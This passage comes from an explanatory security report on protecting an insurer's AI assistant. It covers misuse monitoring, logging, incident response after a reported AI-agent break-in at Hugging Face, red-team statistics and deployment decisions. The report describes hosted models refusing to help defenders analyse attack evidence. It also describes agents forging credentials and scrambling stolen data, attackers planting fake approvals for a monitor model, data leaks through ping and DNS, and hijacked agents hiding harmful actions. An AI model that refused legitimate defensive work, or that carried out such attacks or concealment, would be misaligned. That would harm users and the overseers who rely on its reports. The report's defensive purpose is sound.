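When harmless conversations outnumbered harmful ones 100 to 1, this monitor caught 65.8% of attacks while refusing 1.47% of harmless conversations. The standard monitor caught 55% at the same false alarm rate. The new monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because people who switch accounts tend to reuse variants of the same text.

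The improvement is modest, and it shrinks as harmless traffic grows. The insurer receives 5,000 honest requests for each attack, and a 1.47% false alarm rate would give it 735 false alarms a day. The insurer would do better to start by looking for exact matches. If three policyholders who have never claimed before all ask for payment into the same bank account, ordinary software can find the link, even if each message looks innocent.

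Linking sessions matters more for some models than others. *Magnet* (2026) reports that spreading a task across sessions defeated the safeguards of some models, while others resisted the task however the attacker delivered it. A monitor can also flag a divided task before the last part arrives. According to *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026), an agent working through such a task typically does something suspicious, such as accessing credentials, several requests before it completes the harm.

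### What to log and who may read it

The insurer has to decide before an attack what to record, because it can't reconstruct a tool call that nobody logged. The periods below are examples.

| Record | Who may read it | How long to keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Each tool call, with its details, the user's and assistant's identities, and the gateway's decision | Security staff | One year |
| The number of every claim the search tool returned, without its contents | Security staff | One year |
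| Filter scores, approvals, and the versions of the model and its instructions | Security staff and the team that runs the assistant | One year |
| Full text of messages and answers | Investigators, for a named case and with a second person's approval | 30 days |
| Who opened any of these records | An auditor outside the security team | Two years |

The full text of the conversations is the most useful evidence, but it is also the greatest privacy risk because it will include medical details and complaints about relatives. The insurer can replace bank account numbers with random tokens before storing the text, encrypt it under a separate key, and scan it with software so that employees open only the conversations they need. Recording claim numbers instead of the claims' contents also lets investigators work out whose data leaked without keeping another copy of that data.

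Logs can also leak. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the only customer records they read were operational data about search queries, according to the company's timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

The assistant should have no access to its own logs, and the storage should accept new entries but not changes to old ones. If the insurer uses an AI model to read the logs, an attacker can write instructions to that model too. Testers attacking the monitor built by Brown and colleagues planted fake approvals and fake filter results for it to read. The monitor caught them in 528 of 644 sessions, or 82%.

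### Responding in order

Suppose the gateway rejects three requests for other customers' records in a conversation that began with a claim email. The on-call employee can't yet tell whether this is an attack or a programming error. The first two steps should take minutes, and the employee should start them without waiting to find out.

1. **Stop the assistant's actions.** The employee switches off payments, then the other tools if the rejected calls continue. That person needs authority to do this without finding a manager. Rob T. Lee of SANS, a security training organisation, helped write a review of the Hugging Face break-in that recommends naming an owner for each agent and authorising shutdowns in advance.

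2. **Revoke credentials.** The insurer cancels the assistant's credentials, closes the affected sessions, and replaces any key the assistant could have reached. Cancelling stolen credentials one by one may not be enough. At Hugging Face, the agents obtained a signing key and used it to make valid credentials of their own, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. A company in that position has to replace the signing key.

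3. **Preserve records.** Staff suspend automatic deletion, copy the logs and keep the frozen sandboxes. They also save the assistant's long-term memory and the original email. Rebuilding a machine first could destroy the evidence of what happened on it.

4. **Find what the attacker read or changed.** Investigators start with the tool calls, because the model's own account of its actions may be wrong. If the hijacked conversations returned 140 claims and made 12 payments of $480, the insurer has 140 people's data to consider and $5,760 to recover. It should also look for changed bank details and for instructions left in the assistant's memory.

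5. **Notify those affected.** The insurer tells its bank at once, since a payment may still be recoverable, and then the customers and regulators. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a company normally has 72 hours to report a breach of personal data after learning of it. The insurer should look up its deadlines in advance and tell customers what leaked, even if it doesn't yet know how.

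6. **Fix the permission that allowed it.** Blocking the attacker's wording invites the same attack in different words. If the search tool returned 140 claims to someone entitled to one, the insurer has to correct the search tool.

7. **Retest before restarting.** Staff repeat the original attack and several variations on a copy of the system. They then restore read-only tools first and payments last.

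The fourth step can take much longer than the others. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the attackers' actions from a four-and-a-half-day campaign. noze reports that a simple search of the logs found only 25% of the stolen secrets, because the agents had scrambled the data they sent out. Investigators found the rest after working out the key. They established that the agents had opened five datasets related to the security test, and used network records to rule out bulk copying of an internal database.

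According to SANS, Hugging Face also rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies because it couldn't tell leftover test code from real malware. Replacing a machine can be quicker than proving it safe, provided staff have saved the evidence first.

noze says several of Hugging Face's security systems raised alerts during the attack, but nobody escalated or connected them in time. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that connecting such signals eventually exposed the break-in, which had spread over a weekend. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

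### When the model refuses to help defenders

Hugging Face first sent the thousands of recorded actions to leading hosted AI models for analysis. The providers' safeguards blocked the evidence, which consisted of real attack commands and malicious code. Fortune (2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines, which also kept the credentials in the evidence within the company.

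Cisco Talos uses the term "safety penalty" for this problem, where safeguards meant to protect the public get in the way of legitimate security work. It says switching models delayed the response. Hugging Face's disclosure doesn't mention a delay, and says AI did in hours what would usually take days. But Hugging Face's business includes hosting open-weight models, so another company would probably have lost more time.

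Explaining the purpose of a request doesn't reliably get a model to comply. Scale Labs, which studied defenders' requests, found that the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7% when it removed claims of authorisation from prompts that models had refused. But attackers in the Talos logs often got help by claiming permission. The two findings come from different requests and possibly different models, but they suggest that such claims can lead a model to refuse defenders or to help attackers.

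An attacker can also cause refusals on purpose. WWT's *Stop Defending at the Refusal Boundary* says some malware now contains text designed to make a model refuse to analyse it. Bianco (2026), in *Sorry, I can’t help with that*, warns that a refusal can stall an automated investigation until a person steps in, which gives the attacker more time. The verification programmes run by OpenAI and Anthropic reduce refusals for approved defenders, but a company has to apply before it needs the access.

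### A fallback model and its risks

Organisations have strong reason to keep a tested fallback, so that an investigation can continue if a model refuses requests or is suddenly withdrawn, as Fable 5 was. Hugging Face recommends that companies have a capable model ready to run on their own machines, and adds that this "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

Cisco Talos suggests four arrangements. A company can buy its own hardware, which is expensive and may take months to arrive. It can run a model of its choice on a rented service, although capacity without the provider's filters is often scarce. It can use a gateway that sends refused requests to a second model. Companies in the same industry can also share a model, but they would have to agree on rules and might all need it during the same attack.

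The insurer could rent 16 chips for a three-day investigation for about $4,600, at a hypothetical price of $4 per chip per hour. Renting works only if staff have already installed the model once, timed it and confirmed that enough chips will be available.

They also need to test the model on the kinds of incidents they handle. Bianco reports that Talos compared 66 combinations of models and reasoning settings for security work and found that none was clearly best. More reasoning sometimes produced weaker or blocked answers. The insurer could test the model every few months on ten old incidents with known answers, recording both mistakes and refusals.

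A model that refuses less is also easier to misuse, and the attacker's files it reads may contain instructions for it. The insurer should keep it switched off between incidents and run it in a sandbox that has read-only copies of the evidence but no internet access or credentials. Investigators should check its conclusions against the logs before acting on them.

If the insurer used the gateway arrangement for its customer-facing assistant, the gateway would send every jailbreak attempt that the main model refused to the fallback model, which is the least likely to refuse it. Only the investigation team should be able to reach the fallback model. When the main model refuses a customer's request, the assistant should refer the customer to a member of staff.

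## Testing the whole system and deciding whether it is safe enough

The insurer's incident plan ends with a test before the assistant restarts. Before the assistant first goes live, the insurer needs a more thorough test that covers the tools, permissions and limits as well as the model.

A model's published scores can't replace this test, because the same model can behave differently in different systems. VentureBeat reports that a prompt injection attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed all 200 times in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The chance that at least one of 200 attempts succeeded was 78.6%, or 57.1% with extra safeguards.

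Model scores can also overstate the danger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that when NIST tested DeepSeek's R1-0528, it counted every attempted malicious action, even those the tools blocked. The model tried to send out login credentials in 37% of the relevant runs. That figure is useful for comparing models, but the insurer needs to know how many attempts would succeed. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) treats the model as untrusted and doesn't count a forbidden action as a security violation if the system blocks it in time.

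### Start with the assistant already hijacked

The first test leaves the model out. On a copy of the system with invented customers and a dummy bank account, testers replace the model with a script that makes the most harmful tool calls they can think of. For the insurer, the script would do four things:

1. From one customer's session, it requests 1,000 other customers' claims. Testers count the records that come back.
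2. It requests payments on unapproved claims, to the wrong accounts and above the limit, then sends hundreds of valid requests at once. Testers count the money that leaves.
3. It tries to send data out through replies, links, images, files and every approved website. Each invented record contains a unique phrase, so testers can search outgoing traffic for that phrase and common encodings of it.
4. It continues until someone stops it. Testers time the first alert and the last successful tool call.

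Without this test, a model that resists most attacks could make a broken permission check look sound until somebody found a jailbreak. For a similar reason, *Hidden in Memory* (2026), a study of instructions planted in agents' memories, tests whether a model saves a planted memory separately from what that memory does once it is there. The researchers tested the effects even for models that had refused to save the memory, because following up only the successful attacks would have left too few cases to measure them.

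Ordinary code normally gives the same answer to the same call, so testers learn more by varying a rejected call than by repeating it 300 times. For example, Claude Code once required approval for many commands that could send data to unknown addresses, but not for "ping", which checks whether another computer is reachable. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes how an attacker could use ping to leak secret keys through DNS. Testing only the obvious commands would have missed this.

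### Attackers who adapt

The second test puts the model back and gives skilled people time to attack it. In NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, testers from NIST and AISI developed new attacks on some of AgentDojo's office tasks, then tried them on tasks they had held back. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time against a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 11% for the strongest existing attack. The new attacks also worked on the benchmark's travel, Slack and banking tasks, so a real attacker may not need detailed knowledge of the target.

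Newer models resist more attacks, but *The Attacker Moves Second* found the same gap between fixed and adaptive tests in most of the defences it examined.

The insurer should give its testers a description of the defences and let them see how the assistant responds to each attempt. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* gave attackers ten rounds of this feedback. It also tested attackers who knew nothing about the defence and others who reused pages built to fool a different agent. By comparing these groups in its own tests, the insurer would learn how much its protection depends on secrecy.

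Testers need to check the assistant's actions as well as its replies. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* warns that a hijacked agent can carry out a harmful action and then give the user a reply that shows no sign of it.

They should also report each kind of harm separately. NIST's five test tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to running a malicious program, and the attacks' average success rate across them was 57%. An average like that could fall even as the most damaging attack became more successful.

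### Ordinary customers and later changes

An assistant that rejects every request would pass both tests. The third test therefore uses requests from honest customers, including people who write in other languages, make spelling mistakes or describe distressing injuries. Suppose the insurer replays 1,000 past requests and its controls wrongly block 12 of them. At 50,000 requests a day, the same error rate would send 600 customers to staff. If each customer took ten minutes, the work would fill 100 staff hours a day, so the insurer would have to loosen the controls or hire more people.

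Whenever the model, a tool or a permission changes, the insurer should run fresh attacks and another trial with customers. If the change is to a tool or permission, it should also repeat the scripted test. *Secure LLM Usage* (Aurelius and Vitruvius, 2026) advises companies to fix the model version they use and retest its security after provider updates. A provider may still change its filters without changing the model's name, so the insurer should also run a small set of attacks and ordinary requests every night.

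### What 300 clean tries show

If testers make 300 independent attacks and none succeeds, they can say with 95% confidence that the true success rate is no more than about 1%. At a rate of 1%, the chance of 300 failures in a row is 0.99^300, or 4.9%. When no attack succeeds, testers can estimate this upper limit by dividing 3 by the number of attacks, a shortcut called the rule of three.

By the same formula, an attacker who has 300 tries at a 1% success rate has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The true rate may be much lower, and at 0.1% that chance would be 26%, but the clean test can't show which rate is correct.

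More testing lowers the limit, but however long a clean test is, an attacker with as many tries as the testers could still be likely to get through. Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that testers need 2,995 clean tries to bring the limit down to 0.1%. If attacks did succeed 0.1% of the time, an attacker with about 3,000 tries would again have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

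Kaur also argues against dismissing clean results, because they are good evidence that a failure isn't common. The number of tries needed depends on the stakes. Suppose a wrong decision to deploy would cost 100 times as much as an unnecessary delay, and the insurer initially thinks a risky system and an acceptable one are equally likely. If 1% of tries succeed against a risky system and 0.5% against an acceptable one, the insurer needs 915 clean tries to justify deployment. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, it needs 9,204.

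### Why real tests prove less

These calculations assume that the tries are independent, which they rarely are, because testers often write a few attacks and reword each one. If 300 tries consist of 30 attacks with ten versions each, and the results within each group are slightly correlated (0.1), then under Kaur's correction they are equivalent to about 158 independent tries. The limit rises from 1% to roughly 1.9%.

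Repeated attempts by real attackers aren't independent. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes results for GPT-5.6 Sol in which a single attempt succeeded 3.1% of the time and at least one of 15 attempts succeeded 20.0% of the time. If the attempts had been independent, the figure for 15 would have been 37.6%.

When an expert sends 100 messages and learns from each, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial. If three experts each do this and all fail, the insurer has three trials instead of 300. At 95% confidence, the chance that another such expert would succeed could still be as high as 63%.

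A good campaign can still provide far more evidence than a long list of fixed prompts. Suppose a team would break a weak system 90% of the time and a sound one 10% of the time. One failed campaign multiplies the odds that the system is sound by nine. To find out how good the team is, the insurer can have the team attack a copy of the system with the main defences switched off. If the team can't break that copy, its failure to break the real system is poor evidence of safety.

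The attacks may also differ from those the insurer will face. Kaur found that the prompts in two public safety benchmarks resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled 9,089 real user queries. Those queries came mostly from ordinary users, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the benchmarks match real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare the benchmarks with.

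The insurer should therefore treat a success rate as a rough estimate and make sure it could survive the losses if that estimate is wrong. A payment cap still limits the loss if the true rate is ten times higher than the rate measured in tests.

### Binding duties

The EU AI Act contains the most direct legal duty to protect AI systems from manipulation. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. The EU has postponed this duty until December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment or education, and until August 2, 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The amendments that postponed it took effect on July 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces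 New Rules*.

The duty applies only to systems the Act classes as high-risk. In insurance, the high-risk list covers assessing risk and setting prices for individuals' life and health cover. An assistant that handles storm damage claims would probably fall outside the list, but the insurer should get legal advice before giving it other work.

Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models already have separate duties to test them against attack and secure them. According to ComplexDiscovery, the amendments did not change the August 2, 2026 start date for the AI Office's full enforcement role. The providers' duties may improve the model the insurer buys, but they don't cover the insurer's own tools and permissions.

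The General Data Protection Regulation does cover them wherever it applies to the insurer's data. It requires appropriate security for personal data and regular testing of that security. Neither it nor the AI Act specifies how many attacks a company must try or what success rate is acceptable.

US federal agencies must use the security controls in NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue, and private companies can adopt them voluntarily. NIST is now adapting the catalogue for AI, and its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists five uses of AI that it plans to cover, including assistants, single agents and groups of agents. But the discussion draft that NIST (2026) published in January covers only predictive AI, so a company building an assistant doesn't yet have finished guidance from this project.

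### Voluntary standards and advice

A company can check its plan for gaps against two lists from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit. The 2026 list for language-model applications ranks prompt injection first, followed by disclosure of sensitive information and excessive agency, which means giving a model more tools, permissions or independence than it needs. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the full ranking. The December 2025 list for agents starts with hijacked goals, misused tools and abused identities, according to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*.

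The rankings partly reflect practitioners' opinions. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection wouldn't make the top ten on recorded incidents alone. OWASP attributes the low number of incidents to companies working hard to prevent them. That is plausible, but the number would also be low if practitioners overestimated the risk. The insurer can use the lists to find possible harms, but should rank those harms by its own potential losses.

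MITRE ATLAS is a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, similar to the ATT&CK catalogue that Anthropic used to classify banned accounts. OWASP links the risks it lists to ATLAS, so testers can go from a risk to techniques worth trying. A company that has tried every technique in the catalogue still doesn't know how often a new one would work.

The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) and its foreign partners advise organisations to introduce agents gradually and limit them to low-risk tasks. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the guidance also recommends regular red-teaming and human approval wherever mistakes could have serious consequences.

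None of this gives the insurer a threshold for deciding whether the system is safe enough. According to Aurelius and Vitruvius, specialists haven't agreed on what a language-model security test should cover or what counts as passing. So a buyer can't judge how well a product resists attack from a vendor's statement that it is "aligned with OWASP".

### Stronger models or stronger controls

Specialists disagree about where to spend money. The case for buying a stronger model has improved. In the results Schneier quotes, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5, 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol and 43.9% against a cheaper version, Luna. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack worked on Opus 5's browser agent in 129 test scenarios. Even if the scenarios were independent, that result is consistent with an attack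 success rate of up to about 2.3%, the 95% upper bound given by the rule of three.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, a paper by researchers at Google, Nvidia and elsewhere, argues that better models aren't enough to make AI agents secure. It conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past defences that rely on a model to separate instructions from data. The public evidence so far fits this view. NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes more than 250,000 attacks by over 400 people on 13 leading models, and every model failed at least once. But some models resisted attacks much better than others, so the choice of model still matters.

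A hypothetical calculation for the insurer compares the two kinds of spending. Suppose its assistant faces 50 attacks a day, all aimed at the payment tool, and has no other payment checks. Each successful attack makes the assistant pay out $480 every ten seconds for an hour, unless a cap stops the payments.

| Payment control | Yearly loss if 1% of attacks work | Yearly loss if 0.1% work |
|---|---|---|
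| No cap | $31.5 million | $3.2 million |
| Cap of $10,000 a day | $1.4 million | $178,000 |

A model that is ten times harder to fool cuts the loss by 90%, while the cap cuts it by about 95%. The insurer can also test the cap much more conclusively than the model. Using both cuts the loss by more than 99%, but the remaining $178,000 is still a good reason to check each payment against an approved claim.

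Simple rules have limits too. *NetInjectBench* (2026) tested agents that manage computer networks. Telling the model to be careful reduced unsafe actions from 82.5% of attack scenarios to 25.6%. A fixed list of permitted actions cut this to 5.0%, but also blocked approved changes. A gate that checked actions against a policy allowed no unsafe actions in 240 scenarios.

*Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) argues that some security decisions are too complex for fixed rules and need a model's judgement, but that the model should see only limited, structured information. Limiting the information makes the model harder to manipulate, and the approach is sensible for tasks that code can't fully check.

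The insurer should choose a well-defended model, since switching hosted models usually takes less work than building new controls. It should spend most of its engineers' time on controls over money and data. It should put more of the budget into the model's own resistance to jailbreaks for harms that code can't easily check, such as abusive or dangerous replies.

### Deciding whether to deploy

The insurer can make the decision in five steps, which it should complete for each serious harm:

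1. **State the worst credible loss.** The insurer assumes that an attacker controls the model, and includes the time staff might take to notice.
2. **Name the control that caps the loss.** The control has to work even if the model follows every instruction from the attacker.
3. **Show the test of that control.** The record gives the date, the number of tries, what the testers knew and the result.
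4. **Name who accepts the remaining risk.** That person needs the budget to cover the loss and the authority to switch the assistant off, and shouldn't belong to the team that built it.
5. **List the conditions for not deploying.** The insurer writes these down before testing, so that a launch date doesn't influence them.

The entries below are illustrations.

| Worst credible loss | Control that caps it | Test to pass | Who accepts the rest | Do not deploy if |
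|---|---|---|---|---|
| False payments of $10,000 a day, or $300,000 if nobody notices for 30 days | Daily cap in the payment system | 1,000 simultaneous requests release no more than $10,000 | Head of claims | Only the model's instructions contain the limit |
| One customer's record from a hijacked customer session, or 100 files a day from a staff session | Search permissions and a daily reading limit | 1,000 requests for other customers' claims return nothing, and a staff session stops at 100 files | Executive responsible for customer data | Any forbidden record comes back |
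| $2,000 a day in model charges | Spending cap at the provider | The provider rejects requests once a small test allowance runs out | Finance director | The provider can only send alerts |
| A false promise of cover on a $20,000 claim | Fixed wording for decisions, taken from the claims system | No promise gets through in 300 adaptive attempts, and a scripted false promise never reaches a customer | Head of legal affairs | The assistant can write its own decision on a claim |

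The insurer shouldn't launch the assistant at all if staff can't stop it at night, if the logs don't show which records it read, or if nobody with enough authority will accept the remaining risk. It also shouldn't use the assistant for any task where one mistake could cause a loss the company couldn't survive or reverse, unless a control outside the model prevents that mistake.

A failed condition doesn't have to cancel the whole project. If the payment cap fails its test but the search permissions pass, the insurer can launch an assistant that answers questions about claims and leave payments to staff until engineers fix the cap.
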